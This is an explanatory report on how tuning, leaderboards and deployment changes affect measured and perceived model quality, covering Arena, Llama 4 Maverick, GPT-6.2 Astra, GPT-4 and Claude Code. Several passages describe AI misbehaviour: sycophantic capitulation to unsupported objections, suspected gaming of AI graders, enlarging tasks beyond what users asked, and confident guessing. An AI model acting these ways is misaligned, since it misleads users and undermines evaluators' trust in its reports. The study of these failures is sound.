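Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 55% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

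GPT-4 became less calibrated during tuning, even though its exam scores held steady. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report as evidence that tuning can hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. The paper suggests this happens because most benchmarks give no marks for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that admits uncertainty.

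Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tracked models' confidence through each stage of training in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, starting with the base models, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Tuning widened the gap between a model's first and second choices by a factor of two to twenty. Accuracy changed by a few points on three of the four sets and by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA. The finished models typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 89% and 100%, well above their accuracy.

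This extra firmness complicates tests of sycophancy. Yao and colleagues measure how firmly a model holds an answer as

lead = ln(probability of its own answer) − ln(probability of the suggested answer)

A user's suggestion reduces the model's lead by some amount, called the push. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If a base model gives its own answer a probability of 50% and the user's 25%, its lead is 0.7, the natural log of their ratio. If tuning changes these probabilities to 96% and 2%, the lead rises to 3.9. A push of 2 would then change the base model's answer but not the tuned model's, although the user influenced both equally. A test that counts changed answers would rate the tuned model as less sycophantic. The tuned model would also be more likely to keep a wrong answer when the user is right.

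Yao and colleagues found that sycophancy has two separate origins. Every base model already gave weight to a claim placed in the question, and more if it was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable stranger, so this tendency comes from pre-training. The tendency to back down in conversation comes mostly from later training stages. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept their correct answers, but finished models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

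The effect of preference tuning varied by model family. In the Tülu 3 family, models backed down most after supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every training stage. The main experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded only the answer letter, so a large model that reasons first may behave differently. Still, the tuned models gave up correct answers after a single unsupported objection, and an exam that asks each question only once would not detect this.

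### Reducing the alignment tax

Developers have several ways to limit these losses during training. One is the penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. The quantity that reinforcement learning maximises is then

reward − β × distance from the fine-tuned model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a β between 0.05 and 0.3, and suggests stopping when the MMLU score has fallen by more than about 2% to 5%. These are rules of thumb. The guide says that a lower β reduces the tax because it gives the model more freedom, but it also weakens the protection against reward hacking, so developers have to test the setting for each model. The MMLU check would also have missed most of the damage in the warmth experiments.

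The guide also recommends broader fine-tuning data, and Shi and colleagues' results with well-matched examples support that. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a more technical approach using orthogonal gradient projection. Broadly, this method removes from each training step the part that would interfere with skills the model already has. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can skew a reward towards agreement. Developers can correct the reward by subtracting a penalty for sycophancy, much as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5.

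Some losses from tuning can be repaired afterwards. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges the weights of a tuned model with those of its base model. A larger share of the tuned model improves instruction-following but worsens calibration. For Google's Gemma 3 models, though, the merged versions did better on the two measures together than a simple average of the tuned and base models would predict.

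Light retraining also improves calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with a small Qwen model whose last training stage had been reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, including answers in the model's own words, brought its average expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.034. More reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by raising accuracy, but did not fix the underlying overconfidence. Testers also use similar retraining to bring out abilities that a model does not show by default.

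*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that when GPT-4 was asked to include its confidence in its answer, the figure it gave was much better calibrated than its internal probabilities. The model still had this information after tuning, but a user would have to know to ask for it.

Prompts against sycophancy have a more mixed record. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested six models and found that telling them not to be sycophantic helped moderately but sometimes backfired. Prompting the models to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and they still responded to genuine evidence.

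*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a prompt telling them to put accuracy first. Without the prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. The prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made seven of them more likely to withhold support that the user's situation deserved, such as sympathy for a reasonable complaint. In a smaller trial with four assistants, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of them more likely to withhold such support.

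## Popularity votes and test scores for Llama 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by votes that anyone can cast on their answers. In April 2025 Meta took second place there with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation, but the version it released to the public ranked 32nd. In November 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second on a broad index of capability tests, but many of its early users disliked it.

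### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and reads two answers side by side. The visitor picks one, calls a tie or rejects both, and learns which models wrote them only after voting. Arena fits the votes with the Bradley-Terry formula, as CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* explains. Developers use the same formula to train reward models. By 22 November 2026, Arena's text ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

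Arena reports its scores on the scale of Elo ratings in chess. If model A has rating Ra and model B has rating Rb, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra) / 400))

In the week to 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1503, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the rankings. With a gap of 24 points, about 53% of voters comparing the two models would be expected to prefer Gemini's answer (1 / (1 + 10^(−0.06)) ≈ 0.53).

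To find the margin of error, Arena draws random samples from its votes many times, allowing the same vote to be drawn more than once, and recalculates every rating each time. The spread of the results gives the margin, which was ±10 points for Gemini 4 Carbon on 4,262 votes and ±9 for Fable 5.2 on 5,216. If the two errors are independent, Gemini's true lead was probably between 11 and 37 points, a small advantage equivalent to a win rate between 51.5% and 55.4%.

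Ranks make such differences look larger than they are. In IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* for the following week, the model in 30th place had 1482 points, only 45 fewer than the leader, so the leader would beat it in about 56% of votes.

Nobody checks whether the winning answer is correct. The ratings also depend on what visitors choose to ask, and Arena presents the text ranking as a guide to "everyday chat". A request for a birthday message reveals little about whether a model can do a week of laboratory analysis.

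### Length, formatting and style control

Voters tend to favour long answers and answers with headings, bold type and lists. Even a small preference can greatly affect the ranking. If voters chose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the model with longer answers would score about 70 Arena points higher, which is more than the gap between first and 30th place in November 2026.

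Arena's researchers proposed a correction called style control in a post of August 2024, *Does Style Matter?* They added terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

ln(odds that A beats B) = score of A − score of B + c × style difference

The style difference for length is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), which the researchers then standardize. They calculate similar differences for the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. A regression estimates the models' scores and the style coefficients, c, together by finding the values that make the actual votes most probable. The adjusted ranking uses only the scores, as if the two answers in each pair had the same length and formatting.

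The regression can separate the effect of style from that of quality because a wordy model does not write the longer answer in every contest. In the invented example below, model A writes the longer answer in 80% of its contests with model B.

| Case (invented) | A wins when longer | A wins when shorter | A's raw lead | A's lead after style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good models | 60% | 40% | 42 points | 0 points |
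| A is better | 65% | 45% | 78 points | 36 points |

In the top row, A's whole lead comes from length, since it loses as often when its answers are shorter as it wins when they are longer. In the bottom row, A does better in both cases, and the regression attributes the difference to the model.

In the real data, length mattered far more than any kind of formatting, with a coefficient of 0.249 compared with 0.031 for lists, the next largest. With the correction, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena made the corrected ranking its default in 2025.

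The method has two weaknesses. When an answer is longer because it covers something the other one missed, the regression removes some credit the model earned. The regression also corrects only for features somebody has counted. The 2024 version had no term for flattery, jokes or a cheerful tone, so a model could still gain votes through any of them.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and let anyone download its weights. In the launch post, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the model that people could download. The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta said in a note under a chart that it had optimised this version for "conversationality".

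Developers soon noticed that the two versions behaved differently. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, in which the model often wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji. Arena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Arena tightened its policy and added the released version to the ranking, where it came 32nd, below models that were many months older, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

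A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and that this one was a chat-optimised version that also did well on Arena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He said users were seeing uneven quality because hosting services were still adjusting their set-ups. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

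This gap was in the model's weights, unlike most gaps between an API and a chat app. A developer who downloaded Maverick could not reproduce the experimental version with a system prompt or a higher effort setting, although a prompt asking for emoji and enthusiasm would have imitated some of its manner. Style control explained little of the difference, since it moved the experimental model only from second place to fifth, still far above 32nd. The rest of its advantage must have come from qualities that style control did not adjust for. Arena pointed to tone as well as style in its early analysis.

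It is unknown whether Meta gave up any of the model's skill to get these votes, because it published exam and coding scores for the model it released but no matching set for the experimental one. Meta could have checked with little effort by giving both versions the same mathematics and coding questions at the same settings.

### Testing many versions in private

A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argued that Maverick's result stemmed from how Arena worked. Companies could test unreleased models on the site under code names and then publish only the results they liked. The researchers, many of them from Meta's competitor Cohere, counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. The count is an estimate, because they identified anonymous models partly by asking the models who had made them.

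Choosing the best of many variants raises a score through both luck and real differences between the variants. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a margin of error of ±10 points, the standard error is about 5 points. The highest of 27 random draws is usually about two standard errors above the average, so the winner will look about 10 points better than it is. If the variants' true popularity instead varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best will be about 40 points more popular than the average one, and that lead will remain after more votes.

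Arena replied that it had publicly described private testing in 2024, that any provider could use it, and that a released model keeps collecting new votes, which correct for a lucky early score. It also defended private testing as a way for companies to learn which version people prefer. Arena thereby answered the charge that the ratings are false, but a company that tests 27 versions and keeps the most popular is still tuning its model to Arena's voters, even if it never trains on their votes.

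Singh and colleagues also found that some companies got far more of Arena's data than others. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights shared 29.7%. To measure the effect of this data, they fine-tuned a model on mixtures with and without it. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test that imitates Arena's contests. With 70% Arena data, the model won 49.9%, but its score on the MMLU exam did not improve.

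Arena objected that the experiment did not measure human votes, because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts with a language model as judge. The objection is fair and limits what the experiment can show about the size of the effect. The result is still consistent with those of GPT-4o's prerelease versions, which gained far more in public votes than on tests.

### The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. The same day, the testing company Artificial Analysis placed Astra second on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of science, reasoning, knowledge and work as an agent. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that it scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, released in September. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on a test of scientific research tasks, and only Claude Fable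 5.2 beat it on factual knowledge.

Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index, GPT-6.2 Astra 62, Gemini 4 Carbon 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 59, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a report on the launch from another Chinese technology site. Astra cost an average of $4 per task and Fable $26.54. Fable's lead depended on its most expensive setting. One effort level lower, it tied with Astra at 62, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Astra was also the first model to score 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, using a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models.

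The first reviews of GPT-6.2 Astra were harsh. 极客公园 reports that the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called the model basically unusable eight minutes after the launch, and that the developer Theo Browne wrote a long post about why he hated it. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who is usually patient with new models, found it erratic and odd. He thought it was the first OpenAI frontier release since GPT-4.5 that wasn't an obvious improvement.

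*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) summarises the problems that testers with early access repeatedly encountered. The models got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned assignments too early and wrote summaries that were needlessly hard to follow. One developer reported that a project ran worse after days of attempted improvements. The same testers praised Astra for noticing problems that other models missed, and for its unusual solutions and impressive 3D work.

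On launch day, Sam Altman conceded part of the criticism. He said the models were very smart but needed more work to be "nice to work with", which OpenAI would prioritise in its next releases. Thibault Sottiaux, also of OpenAI, said the company had made substantial changes in the three or four days before launch and that some reviewers had missed them. He was probably right about some of the reviews, since a review published eight minutes after launch must be based on an earlier version.

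Late fixes cannot explain all the complaints, however, because the complaints continued. Ten days after the launch, Mowshowitz still found feedback mostly negative, although some users liked the model. 爱范儿's *GPT-6.2 Astra 刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026), a hands-on review, called the criticism somewhat unfair and added that the cleverest model need not be the most usable. These are the opinions of people who test models for a living or in public, and nobody has published a representative survey of Astra's users.

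The complaints also didn't come from people using ChatGPT for ordinary chat, where the menu still listed the older models. OpenAI offered the new ones in ChatGPT Work, which takes on whole projects, in its coding tool Codex, and through the API. Poor results can do more harm there than in a chat about a recipe, where the user can ignore a clumsy answer. A developer who leaves an agent running for two days may lose two days of work.

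### Votes and capability scores in November 2026

OpenAI's models were already doing worse in votes than in tests before GPT-6.2 appeared. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, compared the Artificial Analysis index from 8 November with Arena's text ranking from about the same date.

| Model | Rank on capability index | Rank in Arena's text votes |
|---|---|---|
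| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 24 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 8 | 3 |

Souissi chose these five to illustrate a contrast, so they overstate the general disagreement between the two rankings. Settings also differ: Opus 5.5, for instance, ran at maximum effort on the index but at "high", a lower setting, on Arena. A fall from third to 36th is still too large for such details to explain, although it may mean losing no more than 57 or 58 of every 100 head-to-head votes against the leader.

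No OpenAI model was in the top ten of Arena's text ranking on 22 November, five days after GPT-6.2 came out, or the following week. Arena lists a new model only after it has collected enough votes, so GPT-6.2 Astra may not have been listed yet. In April OpenAI had held sixth and eighth place, according to MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026). The model in eighth was GPT-5.2 Chat Latest, the version that OpenAI ran in ChatGPT. The newer GPT-5.4 was 16th at its ordinary setting. An older model with more tuning for chat could thus rank above a newer one when users voted on chat responses.

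The same list shows how little the text votes reflect progress among the top models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the list in April. In November it had 1503 points, the same as Fable 5.2, which had the highest capability score of any model on the index. Most voters' questions were presumably easy enough for both models, which can explain why a stronger model doesn't pull ahead. It can't explain why GPT-6 Astra ranked below Opus 4.6, so voters must have liked something about GPT-6 Astra's answers less.

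Arena also runs separate votes on other kinds of work, and OpenAI did much better in those. GPT-6.2 Astra entered the ranking for building web pages at fifth with 1766 points and was seventh a week later, when four of the top ten models were OpenAI's. It was seventh in both weeks in the ranking for agents, which tracks signals such as whether a task succeeded and whether users praised or criticised the result. Human graders at Artificial Analysis put it first for interactive 3D scenes. People therefore judged OpenAI's models poorly for conversation but fairly well for web pages and 3D scenes.

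GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 1766 points for web pages was also practically the same as GPT-6 Astra's 1764, given margins of error of 15 and 8 points. The new model had gained 5 points on the capability index, but these voters showed no detectable preference for its web pages.

### Which complaints were about taste

Altman's phrase "nice to work with" covers faults of both style and substance. A reader may dislike a blunt tone or a dense paragraph even if every statement is correct. But if the model has misunderstood the assignment, its answer is wrong regardless of tone. One way to sort the complaints is to ask whether an expert who didn't care about style would still mark the work down.

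Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, attribute GPT-6.2 Astra's poor reception largely to its manner. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, runs GDPx, a set of 206 difficult tasks from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 16.4%. Gemini 4 Neon, which many people online were calling the best model in the world, scored 10.1%. Kan and colleagues agree that OpenAI's new models are "extremely unpleasant to work with". They argue that most people who post about models do not give them problems hard enough to show differences in ability, so online opinion mostly reflects how pleasant a model is.

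GDPx supports their claim about hard tasks, and the true gap may be wider, since safety filters blocked Astra and Fable on some of the questions. But the same article calls Astra bad at software engineering, the work many of its loudest critics were doing. Similarly, on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol. A programmer who saw no progress in November therefore agreed with the coding tests. The overall index rose because of gains outside coding, which the headline comparison of "great scores, bad reviews" obscured.

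Sol's score fell by 14 points on a test in which models answer questions about a body of code, because it left out key facts more often than its predecessor. A casual reader will not notice such omissions, and the shorter answer may even look better.

Guessing is another hidden fault. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not know the right one, and the rate was 59% for Astra and 55% for Sol at maximum effort. If Astra knew the answers to 600 of 1,000 factual questions, it would answer about 236 of the remaining 400 wrongly instead of admitting that it does not know. A model can therefore have high accuracy and still guess often, and a user who sees only fluent answers cannot tell which ones are wrong.

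The most serious complaint was about how Astra follows instructions. Mowshowitz writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that it often enlarges the task. Benchmarks rarely detect this because a good test question states exactly what counts as success. If a user asks for a small repair to a program, a model that rewrites half of it has failed even if the new code runs. Such a failure is a loss of deployed capability if a fuller instruction would have prevented it. Mowshowitz still finds the model very useful to people who set up work that requires little judgement from it.

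He also suspects that Astra is good at producing what an AI grader will reward. If he is right, some of its test scores are too high, for the same reason that the experimental Maverick's votes were, and the gap between its ability and its reputation is smaller than it appears. He bases this suspicion on users' reports and his own impressions. The results with human graders and on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that skill at pleasing AI graders cannot account for most of Astra's performance.

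Correct behaviour can still annoy people, and an impatient user might vote against a model that stops to ask for permission. On the part of GDPx that tests alignment, Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%. SemiAnalysis attributes much of Astra's lead to healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz doubts that such a test measures alignment well, and he regards Astra as rather badly aligned overall.

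The hard-to-read summaries are a matter of style if the reader can work out what happened with a little effort, but a defect if the reader approves a change without understanding it.

### A trade-off or two separate qualities

A model can lead in both popularity and capability, as Gemini 4 Carbon did in early November. Claude Opus 5.5 came close. Across all 427 models on Arena, the two surely rise together, since a model that cannot answer the question will seldom win the vote. The best few models can all answer it, so differences in manner decide more of the votes between them.

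The evidence on training also suggests that popularity and ability are partly separate. Training on Arena data more than doubled one model's success in simulated Arena contests but did not raise its MMLU score. GPT-6.2 Astra became more capable, but its web pages did not win more votes. Neither improvement required a loss on the other measure, although the warmth experiments suggest that training a model heavily for manner can make it less accurate.

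A trade-off could still exist in how companies divide their effort. Kan and colleagues guess that OpenAI trained the model very heavily with reinforcement learning after fine-tuning it on poor supervised data. That would strengthen skills with checkable answers but leave the model with bad examples of how to talk to people. If they are right, better examples would improve how the model talks without making it less capable. OpenAI has not confirmed this account.

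Efforts to cut costs may also explain GPT-6.2 Astra's unpopularity with voters. OpenAI's models used fewer words than most rivals to reach a given score, and Altman advertised this efficiency. Training a model to save words might also teach it to write cramped summaries and drop facts that the reader needed. In that case, users would be frustrated by the effort to keep prices low, rather than by the model's intelligence. Researchers could test this by showing voters GPT-6.2 Astra's usual answers and a second set written under an instruction to explain each step for a newcomer. If the second set won many more votes at the same accuracy, most of the unpopularity would be due to the model's settings. If voters still rejected it, the problem would more likely be how the model had understood their requests.

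## Complaints that GPT-4 and Claude Code had got worse

Users regularly complain that a model has got worse since its release, even though its name is the same. In mid-2023 many ChatGPT users believed this about GPT-4. A widely read study seemed to prove them right, though its most striking result came from a flaw in the test. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made the same complaint, and Anthropic confirmed the decline and traced it to three changes it had made.

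### The March and June versions of GPT-4

OpenAI's API offered dated versions of its models, called snapshots. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 answered the same questions. In the mathematics test, the researchers asked each snapshot whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. From March to June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

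In March, GPT-4's answers averaged 821 characters and set out the steps of a check before the verdict. In June, they left out the requested steps and averaged about four characters, roughly enough for "No".

Chen and colleagues tested coding on 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site whose automatic judge accepts a program only if it runs and passes a set of tests. The judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers in March and 10% in June. For GPT-3.5, the share fell from 22% to 2%.

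Some headlines declared that ChatGPT was getting stupider, but in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was improving or declining.

### What the prime-number test measured

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering "yes". They repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these prime too, while the June version called almost everything composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction.

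The March answers looked like reasoning, but GPT-4 usually listed the divisors it needed to try and then announced that none of them worked, without doing the divisions. If a model says "prime" with probability g whatever the number is, it scores g on primes and 1 − g on composites. On a test with equal numbers of each

accuracy = (g + (1 − g)) / 2 = 50%

Accuracy on the balanced test does not change when g falls from 97.6% to 2.4%, although the fall looks like a collapse in ability on a test of primes alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that fine-tuning had changed their default answer. Their test left out composites with a factor below 30, which are easier to spot, so a model with some skill on easy numbers could still have failed it.

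They also objected to the coding test. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version of GPT-4 put rows of marks above and below its code. These marks make a chat app display code neatly, but the judge could not run a program that contained them. In a revised version of the study, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and submitted the programs again.

| Programs accepted | March, as written | June, as written | March, extra text removed | June, extra text removed |
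|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 10% | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 2% | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4 had therefore solved 35 of the 50 problems in June, compared with 26 in March. With so few problems, part of that gain may be luck, but its ability to program had certainly not collapsed.

Another result in the revised study is harder to explain away. Chen and colleagues asked the models to count happy numbers, with and without an instruction to work step by step. A number is "happy" if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits leads to 1 (19 gives 82, 68, 100, then 1). In March the instruction raised GPT-4's accuracy from 27.0% to 83.6%. In June it raised accuracy only from 32.0% to 35.2%, and the model mostly replied that there was just one happy number. The March version really could do this task when it worked through the steps, but by June the standard way of prompting it to do so had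 stopped working. A different prompt might have restored the skill. If so, the loss was in deployed capability, like the losses in the warmth experiments that better instructions could undo.

### How a change in behaviour harms users

People whose methods have stopped working take little comfort in the fact that the model still has the ability they need. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that people learn how to prompt a model and have to write prompts differently when it changes. Her colleague Vishal Misra said that such a change can also make a whole application start to misbehave.

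A company might have built a tool in March 2023 that sent GPT-4's code straight to a test server. If its coding problems resembled those in the study, the tool's success rate would have fallen from about a half to a tenth with the June version. One line of code to strip out the marks would have fixed the tool, but the company would first have had to find the cause, which Chen and colleagues describe as particularly difficult in a large software system.

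Formatting can also make a model look as if it has improved. Chen and colleagues tested a ready-made agent that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia and answer complicated questions. The agent could read GPT-4's replies only in a fixed format. In one case, the March version found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format, so the agent returned an error. The share of questions that the agent answered exactly right rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. A developer using this agent would have seen the June update as a large improvement, even though it appeared to cause a fault in the coding tool.

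Developers could protect themselves by staying on a dated snapshot, but OpenAI kept each one for only a few months. In July 2023 the company acknowledged that some tasks might get worse even though most of its measurements had improved. It denied that it had made GPT-4 worse to save money, which many users suspected, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence of this in the study.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why the behaviour changed. McKeown suggested that training to make the model safer might have had side effects. GPT-4 did become more cautious, answering 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. When Chen and colleagues added a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. OpenAI would presumably count those changes as improvements.

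### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is a harness that lets a Claude model read and edit a programmer's files and run commands. In spring 2026, users posted side-by-side answers and benchmark results to show that its work had become less accurate. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), published on 16 April, reported that many suspected Anthropic of weakening the model to cut costs or to free computing power for its newer Mythos model. Anthropic told Axios that it had changed the default level of reasoning, but denied that computing limits or Mythos had anything to do with it.

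A week later, in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company confirmed that quality had fallen and gave three causes.

| Change | In force (2026) | Models | Loss Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | "slightly lower intelligence", no figure |
| Fault that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | No figure |
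| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 3% on one evaluation |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the app seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort was much faster and only a little less capable on most tasks. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added notices telling them so, but most stayed on the default. After more complaints, Anthropic restored high effort and gave the new Opus 4.7 an even higher default. Medium effort also made users' allowances last longer, so people who suspected that the change saved computing power were partly right, whatever Anthropic's motive was.

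The second change was a programming error. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, including its reasons for earlier edits. To make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's break, Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once. Instead, the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. For example, while renaming a function throughout a project, Claude might skip one file because another program depends on it. A few steps later that reason would be gone, and Claude might edit the file too. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the error also used up their allowances faster, because its servers had to reprocess text that would otherwise have been stored.

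The error got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It affected only sessions left idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

### The cost of an instruction to be brief

Anthropic introduced the third change together with Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot. A new line in Claude Code's system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. When complaints continued, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure the effect of each. In one evaluation, the instruction lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it at once.

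Anthropic does not name the evaluation or make clear whether 3% means percentage points. With enough evaluations, one score may fall by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when two models' scores fall by the same amount. Neither figure measures how much harder programmers' work became.

The loss probably occurred because an agent's notes between steps stay in the conversation and help it plan the next step. Anthropic acknowledges that writing at length makes Opus 4.7 smarter on hard problems. Similarly, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 did far worse at counting happy numbers when it stopped writing out the steps. Limiting only the final reply might have caused a smaller loss, but Anthropic did not report separate results for the two limits. The Claude chat app's system prompt also asks for brief replies, and finding out whether this lowers accuracy there would require the same line-by-line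 test.

### Why Anthropic's checks missed the decline

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Many of its staff were also using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the public build, that every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations, and that any change that might reduce intelligence will reach users gradually.

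None of this affected the API. In his commentary on the post-mortem, also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints were grounded in real problems but that the models themselves were not to blame. In this report's terms, deployed capability fell while latent capability stayed the same. A tester who ran a benchmark through the API in April would have found nothing wrong and might have wrongly concluded that Claude Code's users were imagining the decline.

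The dates do not explain every complaint, though. From 11 to 15 April, none of the three changes affected anyone who had installed the fixes. If people complained as often in those five days as in the weeks before, many of the complaints must have had another cause, but Anthropic published no daily complaint counts.

An earlier decline did reach API customers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes poor answers in August and September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. One bug sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in the worst hour and affected about 30% of Claude Code users at least once. Anthropic admitted that it had relied on evaluations too noisy to detect the problem.

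OpenAI's investigation of its coding tool Codex had a less clear result. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team said it had found smaller faults but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. It thought the tool's behaviour had also shifted, partly because of new features such as compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that work can continue. Some complaints were therefore justified, but the simple explanation that OpenAI had made the model worse was probably wrong.

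### How to test the complaints about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Twelve days later, *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 快科技, said that early praise had turned into complaints that the model had become stupid. Chinese-speaking users seemed to be the worst affected, and some believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. The site suspected that a shortage of computing power was the cause. Users told of some improvement after an app update that day, according to the report. It quoted no statement from OpenAI and gave no test scores.

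The complaints could have several causes. A router may have sent requests to another model, or the servers may have had a fault. The mix of users had also changed, because Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and reached ordinary subscribers over the following days. Or the novelty may have worn off, as people notice more of a model's limits and give it harder work the more they use it. 快科技 remarked that such complaints appear within days of every big release, which is consistent with both fading novelty and servers overloaded by the rush to try a new model.

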